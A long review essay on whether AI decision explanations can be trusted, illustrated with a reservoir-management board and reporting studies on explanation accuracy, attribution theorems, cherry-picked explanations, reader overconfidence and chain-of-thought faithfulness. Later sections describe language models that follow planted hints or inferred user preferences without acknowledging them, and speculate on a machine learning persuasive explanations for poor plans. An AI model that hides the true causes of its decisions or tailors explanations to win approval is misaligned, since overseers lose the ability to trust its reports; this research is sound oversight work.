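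In one example, the robot rejects a route that is 5 minutes shorter because it would add 0.4 expected collisions. The program looks for a sizeable improvement because people would learn nothing about the robot's priorities from a route that saved two seconds. Intrusiveness has no natural unit, so instead of a score the program reports how many places on the route are private or semi-private, in phrases such as "somewhat intrusive at 2 locations".

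The refusal also puts a limit on the robot's exchange rate between time and safety. Let a be the weight on a minute of travel and b the weight on a collision, and suppose that the two routes are equally intrusive. The robot prefers its own route only if the time it would save is worth no more than the extra collisions:

5a ≤ 0.4b, so b ≥ 12.5a

The robot therefore treats one collision as at least as bad as 12.5 minutes of delay. A building manager who knows the robot is well padded, and would accept a collision to save ten minutes, can now object to that trade-off without knowing how the planner searches for routes.

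### Ninety-nine people and a delivery robot

Sukkerd and colleagues tested whether these explanations help people notice that a robot has the wrong priorities. They recruited 106 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and kept the answers of the 99 who passed their checks. Each participant received a list of prices, such as $1 for every second of travel, which stood for the priorities of an imaginary user. Participants saw three delivery plans, one at a time, and judged whether each was the best available at those prices. About half the plans were the best available, and the researchers had produced the others by giving the robot different priorities.

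All 99 participants saw the route on a map and its totals for time, collisions and intrusiveness. Fifty also saw the explanation, which described one to three alternatives. The explanations multiplied the odds of a correct judgement by about 3.8 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 7.1). The odds of a correct judgement were 0.36 times as high for plans that did not fit the prices as for plans that did.

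Odds can make an effect sound larger than it is. The study's regression estimates imply the following chances of a correct answer for a typical participant and question.

| Plan | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the given priorities | 68% | 89% |
| Does not fit them | 44% | 75% |

Without an explanation, people did slightly worse than chance at spotting a robot with the wrong priorities. They were about as confident on mismatched plans as on matched ones, so they couldn't tell when they were wrong. Explanations raised confidence by 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 4, but about a quarter of the people given an explanation still mistook a mismatched plan for a matched one.

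The explanation may have helped mainly by showing people what else the robot could have done. A participant who knew only that a plan cost $700 had to study the map to guess whether a cheaper one existed. Someone who also saw an alternative could add up its cost with a calculator, and if it came to $650, the robot's plan was not the best. The experiment cannot separate this benefit from that of hearing the robot's rationale, because no group saw the alternatives alone. If the alternatives provided most of the benefit, that would reassure a forum worried about invented reasons, because it could compare the plans itself as long as the totals were right, whatever reason the machine gave for rejecting an alternative.

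This is an early result from one small study. The participants were practised online workers who had passed a qualifying test, and they applied somebody else's priorities, already expressed in dollars. A farmer, by contrast, rarely knows how many kilowatt-hours a salmon is worth to her. The plan also fitted on a map of one building, and all its consequences would have occurred within minutes.

### When the gains and losses arrive

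A total can leave out important differences between river policies. Suppose two policies both lead to six failed harvests over 30 years. One spreads them out, while the other puts all six in the first decade and ruins most of the current farmers. The policies would look equal in a comparison of undiscounted totals.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) breaks the discounted total up by time. The method estimates the expected outcome at each step separately, so people can see on a chart when each outcome is likely. If the outcome is an event such as a flood, each estimate is the chance of that event at that step. The method can also chart the expected outcomes of an action the machine did not choose, so people can compare the two futures.

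Ruggeri and colleagues tested the method on a simulated taxi that has to fetch a passenger without running out of fuel, while traffic randomly delays it. With 10 units of fuel, the charts showed a likely pickup at steps 4 and 5 and a drop-off at steps 9 and 10. With 9 units, the taxi was likely to refuel first, which delayed the pickup until around step 18. The charts therefore made it clear that one unit of fuel had changed the strategy. They also showed that with 10 units the taxi risked running out at step 10 if it met traffic three times, which a single total would have concealed. This gives designers another way to spot a wrong priority, and Ruggeri and colleagues point out that a designer who disliked the risk could raise the penalty for running out.

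The charts covered about 30 steps, and the researchers did not test whether people understood them. Extending them matters because, with the discount factor of 0.995 used earlier for the reservoir, a chart of the first 30 months would omit about five-sixths of the discounted weight in a 30-year total. A full set of charts for twelve objectives would have 4,320 points, but people can read a curve at a glance.

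Accuracy is a bigger concern. The taxi estimates were very close to the truth on average, but the worst ones were far off. The largest errors in an event's probability ranged from 12 to 28 percentage points for actions the taxi had chosen, depending on the event, and from about 20 to 78 points for actions it had not chosen. A farmer who asked what a high release in March would have led to would need estimates for an action that was not chosen. Averages can also mislead. A lake with an even chance of being full or empty in year 20 appears half full on such a chart. Ruggeri and colleagues suggest that future work predict the whole range of outcomes.

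People can't learn from a timetable of outcomes which of the machine's behaviours produce them. In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) try to find out by removing one behaviour at a time. They record a trained machine at work, cut the recordings into stretches of 20 steps, and use a program to group similar stretches together. They then train one copy of the machine on all the recordings and further copies on recordings with one group left out. If a copy trained without a certain behaviour has a different balance between the objectives, that behaviour probably helped to produce the original balance.

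One of their test machines is a simulated two-legged robot that has to run fast and save energy. When the two objectives had equal weight, leaving out one group of movements raised the copy's speed score by 34% and lowered its energy-saving score by 15%. The recordings showed that these movements were small, slow hops. Leaving out a group of longer strides lowered the speed score by 29% and raised the energy-saving score by 11%. These results support an explanation that anyone can understand, which is that the robot takes short hops to save energy. A similar analysis of the reservoir might find that the machine helps the farms at the expense of electricity when it holds back water in late winter.

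The copies are a weak point because the explanation describes them, not the machine they imitate. The running robot's full copy scored about 10% lower for speed than the original machine, and in one test with a swimming robot the gap was 36%. Results can also be hard to interpret. When leaving out a group lowers both scores, the habit may have served both objectives, or the copy may have had too little to learn from. When speed had three times the weight of saving energy, no single group made much difference to the running robot, so the method could not single out a habit. Rajapakse and colleagues tested only pairs of objectives, in runs of at most 500 steps, and did not check whether the results helped people.

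### Learning a machine's concepts

All these methods describe decisions in terms people already have, such as fuel, collisions and hops, but a machine may rely on patterns people have no words for. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) looked for familiar chess ideas, such as control of the centre, inside a network that plays at grandmaster level. They detected these ideas with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy in the deeper layers, which contribute most to the network's strong play. An explanation in ordinary chess terms might therefore miss much of what makes the network good.

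Another option is to teach people the machine's concepts. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried this in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025, first released in 2023). AlphaZero became far stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself. The researchers compared the program's internal activity along its preferred line of play with that along worse lines, and searched for simple patterns that were consistently stronger in the preferred one. They kept only patterns that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn from examples and that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games. The first filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

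They then worked with four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Without being told what the concepts were, each grandmaster tried to solve a set of puzzles built around three or four of them, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried a new set based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
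| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. Their results improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

One puzzle illustrates what they were learning. A grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved it further up the board, provoking a pawn move that weakened the black king, and then brought it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. A few moves later AlphaZero gave up its queen for two lesser pieces, which would have lost the game if the king had not been weakened. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept beforehand and two of four afterwards.

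The study had no control group of grandmasters who took both tests without seeing AlphaZero's solutions, or after seeing solutions unrelated to the concepts. The grandmasters might therefore have improved because the second set of puzzles was easier, although the researchers divided the puzzles at random. The solutions may also have encouraged them to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think players at this level are less prone to it, since they look for unobvious moves anyway. In the researchers' experiments with weaker versions of AlphaZero, versions trained on examples of a concept improved more than those trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The researchers call the human study a proof of concept and ask for a larger one. Nobody seems to have published a controlled version with players of this strength.

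Broader evidence comes from the board game Go. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites 2023 research by Shin and colleagues, which found that human players improved after superhuman programs appeared, as they moved away from traditional strategies. Those players had years to study the programs' moves and could test new ideas by playing them.

Learning a concept is useful to a forum but not enough. A grandmaster who has absorbed one of AlphaZero's ideas can anticipate its moves and may notice when one looks out of place. But Schut and colleagues admit it is not obvious what the puzzles for a concept have in common. The grandmasters got better at applying the ideas to new cases, which resembles part of what Hills requires for moral understanding. A board also needs a statement it can dispute.

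The puzzles also counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. That is reasonable in chess, where everyone agrees on what counts as winning and AlphaZero wins. It would be a poor test for the reservoir, because engineers who learned to predict the machine's releases might simply have learned its priorities, including the wrong ones, and could become less likely to object to them.

### From three objectives to twelve

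The robot experiment gives some reason for optimism about larger problems. Its method produces at most one alternative for each objective, so a plan with three objectives needs up to three comparisons containing nine differences in total, and a plan with twelve needs up to twelve comparisons containing 144. A board could read all 144 in an afternoon. If its members had a price for every objective, as the participants did, they could add up twelve costs almost as easily as three.

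The exchange rates would be harder to find, because the region might need the 132 counted earlier, or more. The machine's refusals would also become less informative. When a plan changes only time and collisions, a refusal puts a clear limit on one exchange rate. But if a plan would help the farms and slightly worsen eight other objectives, a refusal shows only that those eight losses together outweighed the gain. A farmer could not tell from this whether the machine gave too little weight to her crops or too much to boating.

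The program can also mislead people because, when it looks for a route that improves one objective, it still weighs all the others as the robot does. Suppose a resident cares more than the reservoir machine does about both fish and wetlands. The plan she would like best may help both. But the program's alternative that is better for fish can sacrifice wetlands, because the program gives them as little weight as the machine does, and its alternative that is better for wetlands can sacrifice fish for the same reason. She may dislike both alternatives and wrongly conclude that the machine's plan is the best one for her. With three objectives, there are only four combinations of two or more that a person might value differently from the machine, but with twelve there are 4,083.

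She could avoid this by asking her own question, such as what the best plan would be if fish and wetlands each had to do 10% better. Sukkerd and colleagues mention that a user's query could set the target for an alternative. But she would still have to know what to ask for, and someone would have to describe the resulting plan to her. Unlike the robot's routes, a 30-year policy is not easy to draw on a map, and Sukkerd and colleagues leave aside the general problem of summarising policies.

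The region could also sort the twelve objectives into three groups, such as money, safety and nature, and explain the plan in those terms. That would bring the problem closer to the one in the experiment, but it would hide every tradeoff within a group, so whoever chose the groups would decide which losses people could see. For example, fish might do badly for 30 years while the total for nature looked good because the wetlands were thriving.

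Dividing the reading among the people affected might work better. The farmers could study the comparison in which irrigation improves, the boat owners the one in which boat traffic improves, and each town the one about its own floods. They know their own losses well and have a reason to look closely. Each group could say whether the machine had given too little weight to the group's concerns, and nobody would have to read all 144 numbers. If several groups made that complaint, the board would still have to decide between them, because giving more to one may mean taking from another.

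## What does a simplified explanation leave out, and when does it mislead?

The explanations that helped people judge the delivery robot covered all three of its objectives. A board with twelve objectives may prefer to hear only about the largest gains and losses, but those alone can favor the wrong plan.

Suppose the board must choose between two reservoir plans, A and B. The machine has converted every objective to a common scale, using weights the region approved, so the plan with the higher total is better.

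| Objective | Plan A's lead over plan B |
|---|---|
| Electricity | +9 |
| Irrigation | −5 |
| Boat traffic | +4 |
| Each of the other nine | −1.2 |
| Total | −2.8 |

The three largest differences add up to +8, so a board that read only those would wrongly choose plan A, even though every number it read was correct. The nine small losses add up to −10.8, which makes plan B better by 2.8. A slightly longer summary would not help, because a board reading the twelve differences in order of size, largest first, would have to read ten before the running total turned negative.

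The board cannot detect the problem from the summary. Because the summary lists the three largest differences, the board knows that none of the nine omitted ones exceeds 4 in either direction, but together they could add up to anything between −36 and +36. The same problem can arise whenever a plan brings large gains on a few objectives and small losses on many.

### Losses that do not add up

The table also assumes that each objective can be scored separately. Suppose that losing either the wetlands or the salmon run would lower a plan's score by 2 points, but losing both would lower it by 10, because the region's otters can live off either one but would die out if they lost both. A plan sacrifices both, and the board asks how much each loss contributed to the 10-point drop.

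SHAP, a widely used program that divides the credit for a result among the factors behind it, would attribute 5 points of the loss to the wetlands and 5 to the salmon. If the region saved the wetlands, it would regain 8 points, and saving the salmon as well would add only 2. But a board member who read SHAP's figures would expect to regain 5 points by saving the wetlands. A list with one number per objective can't show how the two losses interact.

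Tests that change one factor at a time can't detect interactions between factors. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this limitation in its own method. The full SHAP calculation accounts for interactions, but it has to consider every combination of factors, which means 4,096 combinations for twelve factors and about a trillion for forty.

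### Many true accounts of one decision

An official who supported plan A could truthfully tell the board that the plan's gains on electricity and boats are more than twice its loss on irrigation. An opponent could truthfully reply that the plan is worse on ten of the twelve objectives. They disagree about whether a few large effects deserve more attention than many small ones.

Even the rule "mention the largest differences" depends on a value judgement, because the weights determine which differences are largest. If irrigation had twice the weight, its −5 would become −10 and head the list. Farmers who think the machine gives irrigation too little weight would therefore get a list sorted by the weights they dispute.

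Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, found that many short explanations can fit a single decision. In a standard German credit dataset with 20 facts about each applicant, they looked for counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have reversed the decision, such as an income €10,000 higher. With a common kind of opaque model, they found more than 100 such explanations for each applicant. In another test, they applied four explanation programs to the same prediction. One of the programs, SHAP, gave a large role to one fact, while another ranked a different fact first. They concluded that there is no objective reason to prefer one plausible explanation to another.

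That conclusion is too strong if the reader has a definite question. A farmer who wants to know whether more rain would have brought her water doesn't need an account of boat traffic. Her question narrows what the explanation should include a good deal, but not if the river authority decides which question to answer.

### What the attribution theorems rule out

Feature attribution methods such as SHAP give each input a number for its contribution to a result. These numbers can be useless for predicting what would happen if an input changed, even though they seem more objective than an official's summary because they follow fixed mathematical rules. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that two popular rules, completeness and linearity, can cause this problem. Completeness requires the numbers to add up to the difference between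 this result and the average result in a comparison group. Linearity requires that when a model simply adds up a separate effect for each input, each input's number depends only on that input's own effect.

Suppose a bank scores applicants on income alone. Maria scores 60 and the average applicant scores 50. Completeness requires the inputs' contributions to add up to that 10-point difference, so income is assigned +10. This number depends only on Maria's current score and the average, and would be the same whether a slightly higher income raised her score, lowered it or left it unchanged. Maria may therefore be misled if she takes the +10 to mean that earning more would raise her score.

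The general proof extends this to many inputs. For any number and any behaviour near the case in question, some sufficiently flexible model has both. So in the worst case, a person who sees only the numbers can't do better than guess. A test that catches 80% of the models in which earning more hurts could also raise a false alarm about 80% of those in which it helps. The theorem covers neural networks of reasonable size, but not models that only add up weighted inputs.

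A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on real data. SHAP and a similar method were close to random guessing at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output. Simpler methods that examine only the model's behaviour near the case, including LIME, sometimes did better on tables of data, but every method was close to guessing on images. They suggest changing the input and running the model again, many times if necessary. This takes little computation for a loan decision, but for a reservoir each rerun may mean planning 30 years again.

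Later work has extended the negative results and found partial ways around them. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) showed that standard attribution can fail even for very simple functions when one group of inputs is correlated, but that attributing results to whole groups of inputs can work. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) gave a computer-checked proof that when inputs are closely correlated, no ranking can reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and put every input in order all at once. For example, income and the ratio of debt to income tend to move together. If a bank's model relies more on income, retraining it from a different random starting point can produce an equally good model that relies more on the ratio. The researchers found this instability in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

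One proposed solution is to train many models, average each input's SHAP value across them, and report a tie where two inputs are interchangeable. The average is stable, but it describes a family of possible models, whereas a rejected applicant wants to know which input counted against her in the model the bank used.

### When the explainer and the reader want different things

These ambiguities matter less when everyone wants the same outcome. Bordt and colleagues call a setting cooperative if the parties share a goal, as when doctors help a company build a program to detect skin cancer. They call it adversarial if the parties' interests conflict, as when a bank deals with an applicant who may sue it. The applicant could use an explanation against the bank, so the bank has a motive to choose the one that is hardest to challenge.

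The party explaining a decision can mislead without lying, because it can choose the explanation program, the program's settings, the comparison group, and even the decision model. On one medical dataset, two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their explanations differed even for a patient about whom they agreed. An outsider would struggle to show that any of these choices was wrong. Bordt and colleagues conclude that explanations produced after the fact cannot do what the law wants from them in adversarial settings. An examiner needs permission to query the model to check whether an explanation fits it, and they argue that with this permission she would do better to test the model's decisions directly. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that someone who challenges a LIME explanation is challenging another program's approximation of the model instead of the model itself.

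The conclusion goes a little too far, because an explanation can show an examiner where to look. Few people would have thought to test a wolf detector on huskies in the snow before LIME highlighted the snow. But this benefit disappears if the explainer can steer the examiner towards harmless tests.

Bordt and colleagues observe that a person has more reason to explain truthfully if she expects to deal with the same people again and they can detect a false explanation. A river authority will deal with the same farmers for decades, but the farmers may take just as long to detect a false explanation, because they may be unable to tell a false account of year 25 from a true one until that year arrives.

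More recent studies have examined how well an auditor could detect such selection. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) defines cherry-picking as giving an explanation that does not rank highest under the provider's own rule. In its example, Bob runs a system that refuses Alice a loan. He tells her that she would have got it with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. This is true, but she would also have got it if she had identified as male. Bob's stated rule was to give the explanation with the fewest changes, but he gave one with two changes instead of one to hide the role of gender.

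Researchers simulated a provider who secretly avoided explanations that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor with the code and the stated rule found nothing wrong in the first ten cases and had to examine 100 to find eight that broke the rule. A cleverer provider could look at the possible explanations first and then announce a respectable rule that favoured the one he preferred. Publishing every prediction would not solve the problem either. According to the review *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), an organisation can still present an unfair model as fair if auditors rely on explanations instead of inspecting the model.

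### What explanations do to readers

Even an honest explanation can mislead if it makes people more willing to agree with a model without making them better judges. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 240 people who had bought or assessed used cars. Each participant judged whether the asking price in each of 16 listings was reasonable or too high. An AI model advised them on every listing and was right 75% of the time. Half the participants also saw the model's reasons.

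| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the advice when it was right | 69.9% | 74.6% |
| Rejected the advice when it was wrong | 40.0% | 37.7% |

People given explanations rejected slightly less of the wrong advice, though the difference was small enough to be chance. The explanations therefore did not appear to help people tell good advice from bad, but the experiment might have missed a small improvement because each person saw only about four pieces of wrong advice. The explanations still improved decisions overall, because they led people to agree more often with an adviser that was usually right. Someone who accepted all the advice would have scored 75%, while the four groups in the experiment averaged between 62% and 67%. The same explanations could have made decisions worse if the adviser had been less reliable than the people it advised.

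In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 participants each assessed eight claims that a fact-checking program had labelled true or false, and chose whether to use the program's verdict or do more research. Some saw an explanation of the verdict, some saw an explanation of the program's uncertainty, and some saw neither. Everyone could also click to open the two documents used as evidence for each verdict.

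Participants used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the incorrect ones, and the type of explanation made no detectable difference. But they checked less when they had an explanation. Only 55% to 57% opened all the documents, compared with 83% of those without one. This did little harm here, perhaps because many people still opened at least one document and some noticed when an explanation didn't match it. It would matter more in decisions about a river, where there might be far more evidence behind a summary.

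Explanations also tend to raise people's confidence more than their understanding. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people tried to predict how a language model would answer further questions. Explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should. Explanations and other measures to improve people's reliance helped in seven, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. The results may depend on what an explanation contains. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) cites research in which explanations improved people's judgement when they showed where a person's reasoning differed from the model's.

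### Length, agreement and confidence

Writers on AI often repeat that longer explanations make people more confident without making them more accurate. Koch traces the finding to experiments in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024). Across the experiments, 301 people estimated the chance that a language model had answered a question correctly. Some saw answers with a long explanation, a short one, or only a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". The long explanations raised confidence the most.

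The researchers measured judgement by how often a person rated a correct answer higher than an incorrect one. Guessing would score 0.5. People scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation beyond the phrase, which is no real difference. The models' internal confidence scored about 0.75 or better, so readers did not receive information that could have helped them. The models are now old, but the weakness was in people's ability to judge the answers.

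Agreement can persuade people in the same way. Half of the car buyers also saw two separate verdicts from the AI model, one based only on the photographs and the other only on the written specifications. When the two verdicts agreed, seeing them raised acceptance of correct advice from 70.8% to 80.0% but cut the share of errors people caught from 37.5% to 25.0%. The agreement was no evidence that the advice was right, because Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that the advice was right equally often whether or not the verdicts agreed. When the verdicts conflicted, showing them changed almost nothing. A reservoir board could make the same mistake if it heard that a release was good for farms, boats and electricity and counted these as three reasons for confidence, when all three estimates relied on one rainfall forecast.

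Other cues also affect people's confidence. Some of Warren and colleagues' participants gave more credence to documents that contained statistics, although they did not know who had written them. Koch describes an experiment in which people's confidence in their *own* judgement followed the confidence an AI system expressed, and stayed high after the system was gone.

None of these cues depends on the advice being right. If engineers trained a machine partly on whether boards accepted its explanations, it could learn to give long explanations with numbers and apparent agreement, even when its plans were poor. These experiments may understate that danger because none of them used a machine built to win people over.

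### When a simplification is safe

A board could safely have used the short comparison of plans A and B if one more line had shown how much the missing lines mattered, such as "all other objectives together, −10.8". If the machine could not calculate that total exactly, an upper limit on the size of each omitted difference might be enough. For example, if nine omitted differences were at most 0.8 each, they would add up to no more than 7.2 and could not overturn a lead of 8.

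Engineers can measure the error in an explanation that approximates a machine's behaviour by checking the explanation's predictions against what the machine does in new situations. They should report the error separately for floods and droughts, since an explanation that is right in 98% of months may be wrong in the few that matter most. People also have to notice the error. Steyvers and colleagues calculated that readers would have judged answers more accurately if the wording had matched the model's internal confidence, with "I am not sure" attached to the low-confidence answers.

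Knowing an explanation's error offers little protection if the explainer also chooses what to measure and mention. Hinns and colleagues therefore recommend committing in advance to a procedure for producing explanations. Zhang and colleagues analyse how an auditor should choose which factors to check when she can't check them all. Checking the factors that a machine reports as important rewards leaving factors out of the report.

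Suppose that changing a certain factor reverses the machine's decision half the time. The auditor changes it three times, counts the reversals, and penalises the report by the square of the gap between the reported and observed rates. An honest report of 0.5 loses a twelfth of a point on average, because three trials can never split exactly in half. If the auditor checks only the factors that the report says matter, a false report of 0 is never checked and loses nothing. But if she picks some factors without looking at the report, a false 0 loses a third of a point on average each time she picks that factor. If all the factors were like this one, honest reporting would lose less than reporting 0 for every factor once she chose more than a quarter of her checks this way. Zhang and colleagues told five commercial language models the payoffs and had them choose between these two strategies.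 The models almost always switched when the auditing rule changed.

The people affected by a decision can make some of the choices about what its summary includes. Farmers, for example, could name the objectives they want covered, and a court or an elected council could set the rule for the rest.

Readers also need a right to ask for more, because no fixed summary can cover every question. The board member who read that the wetlands and the salmon had each lowered the score by 5 points could have discovered the interaction by asking what would happen if the region saved only the wetlands. Warren and colleagues' results suggest that people will use such a right if the evidence is easy to reach. About two-thirds of their participants opened every document, whereas in earlier studies that offered links to outside sources, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on them.

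Organisations do not always honour such rights. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) lists cases in which companies delayed or never provided data they had promised or were legally required to provide. During a 2020 study of political polarisation on Facebook, the algorithm under study changed without notice. An auditor of a machine that manages a reservoir would need a deadline for answers and a way to confirm that the machine she was querying was the one running the dam.

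## Are the reasons a machine states the ones it acted on?

The reservoir machine might say that it released little water in March to protect the towns' drinking water. An auditor could check the forecasts and find this precaution sensible. But the machine can also read the river authority's files, and in one memo the minister promises the marina a full lake by Easter. If the memo produced the decision, protecting the drinking water was a normative reason for the low release but not the machine's motivating reason.

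Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasons match what produced the decision. It is separate from soundness. An official who admits to taking a bribe gives a faithful account of a bad decision. The machine's account of the March release may be sound but unfaithful.

Most research on this question concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots. Many now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, but they may rely on something they did not write down. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) cites experiments in which leading models worked through several steps without writing any of them. It also cites the argument that hard problems often force models to write out their reasoning, which would make the written reasoning more informative for complex decisions than for easy ones.

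### Planting a hint

Researchers usually can't tell what caused a model's answer, so they add a cause of their own and check whether the model mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models on 498 multiple-choice questions in four steps.

1. The model answers the plain question.
2. It answers again with a hint that favours a wrong option, such as a sentence reporting that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
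3. If the answer moves to the hinted option, Young counts the hint as an influence.
4. Another model reads the written reasoning and judges whether it acknowledges relying on the hint.

A model that switches from B to C passes if it credits the professor, and fails if it gives a new argument for C without mentioning the professor.

Tests of this kind go back to 2023. Young recounts that Turpin and colleagues showed that year that suggested answers and patterns in the position of correct answers swayed models whose explanations never mentioned these cues. Later models trained to reason at length mentioned such cues more often. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 described a cue's influence 59% of the time, against 7% for a DeepSeek model without that training. Using a different set of hints, the AI company Anthropic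 found lower rates in 2025, with 39% for DeepSeek-R1 and 25% for its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Young's newer results show higher rates of acknowledgement. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best. The kind of hint mattered more than the model's size, which predicted very little.

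| What the hint claimed | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A professor favours this option | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question marks it as correct | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% |
| It comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

The models were most likely to disclose hints that suggested cheating and least likely to disclose social pressure. This is a problem for a forum because officials often wrongly defer to an important person or to their own earlier decisions, and such deference is hard to detect from outside.

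The exact percentages are not very reliable. Young rescored the same answers with a different method, which searched for telltale phrases and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models. The overall rate rose from 69.7% to 82.6%, and one model's rate rose from 68.3% to 98.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in Anthropic's, perhaps because Young's hints were blunter and the judge more lenient. All the hints also pointed to wrong answers, so the results may not apply to influences that lead a model to a good decision.

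People affected by a decision often see only the final answer. A rough keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the written reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young infers that models suppress the acknowledgement, but they may have left it out because the question asked them only to choose an option.

### Preferences and weights

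*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer parallel to river management than exam questions do. The study gave 15 models questions on which people's values or expertise differ, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. Extra material, either in the user's message or in a file that a software tool had fetched, revealed which side the user would favour. It was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer them.

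The researchers checked whether the written reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer to the user. All 15 models recorded it less often when the preference came from a tool than from a message, and less often when they had to infer the preference. The gap between messages and tools ranged from 8 to 77 percentage points. All 11 models that took a separate test identified the preference correctly more than 80% of the time, so poor reading comprehension was not the main cause.

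A forum would want to know how often an answer follows the preference silently:

silent following = (share of answers that follow the preference) × (1 − share of those that record the decision)

If half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning records that decision in 40% of those, then 30% of all answers (0.5 × 0.6) follow the preference with no record of the decision in the reasoning.

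Some silent matches may be coincidences. Every scenario appeared with each of two opposed preferences, so a model that ignored the preference and took a side would match it about half the time. The actual match rate was between 43% and 58%, depending on the condition. Gema and colleagues reduced the problem by counting only cases in which the same model had not taken a side when shown no preference, but the preference may still have had no influence in some of those cases.

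A reservoir machine would receive most of its information from files and would have to infer the minister's wishes from remarks like her promise to the marina. The models recorded least under these conditions. Instructing them to attribute information to its source narrowed the gap between messages and tools in only seven of the 15, and in some of those mainly because the models more often followed preferences in messages without recording them.

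A board would also want to know whether the machine can accurately report how heavily it weighs each factor. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to imitate 100 imaginary people. Each person made one kind of choice and had randomly generated weights on five features. "Macbeth", for example, chose between flats by features such as ceiling height and floor area. The models saw examples of the choices but not the weights. The researchers inferred from new choices how heavily the models weighed each feature, then asked the models in separate conversations to report those weights.

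The correlations between reported and actual weights were 0.54 and 0.50, where 1 would be a perfect match. After further training on correct reports for half the people, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75 for the other half. Models without the original training scored close to zero, so common sense about what buyers like could not explain the results. Squaring the correlations shows that the reported weights accounted for 25% to 29% of the variation in the actual weights before the extra training and about 55% afterwards.

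That is good enough to give a board something to investigate, but not to settle whether the salmon received a fair weight. The reservoir is also a harder case because it has twelve objectives and shifting exchange rates. But the method of checking is still useful, since a board could have engineers infer the machine's weights from thousands of simulated choices and compare them with the weights it reports.

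*Position* (2026) describes a way to test a single decision by changing the factors presented as decisive in the model's reasoning and checking whether the model then behaves as that reasoning implies. Engineers could give the reservoir machine a forecast in which the towns have plenty of drinking water. If it still ordered a low release, drinking water alone would not explain the decision. The stated reason might still be partly true, because either the drinking water or the marina might have been enough on its own to make the machine order a low release.

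### Defending a verdict under questioning

A machine that invents its reasons might be expected to struggle with a forum's follow-up questions. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert, 2026) tested this with nine models and 200 moral dilemmas in which no option was clearly right. It used the philosopher Douglas Walton's catalogue of common types of argument, which lists critical questions for each type. One critical question for an argument from consequences is how likely those consequences are.

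1. The model gives a verdict in its own words. The researchers separate the reasoning it wrote beforehand from the justification it offers the reader.
2. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, identifies the main type of argument in each text and fits the matching critical questions to the dilemma.
3. The model under test answers the questions, once to defend its reasoning and once to defend its justification.
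4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 score each defence. They judge whether its claims are believable, whether they bear on the conclusion and whether they support it well enough.

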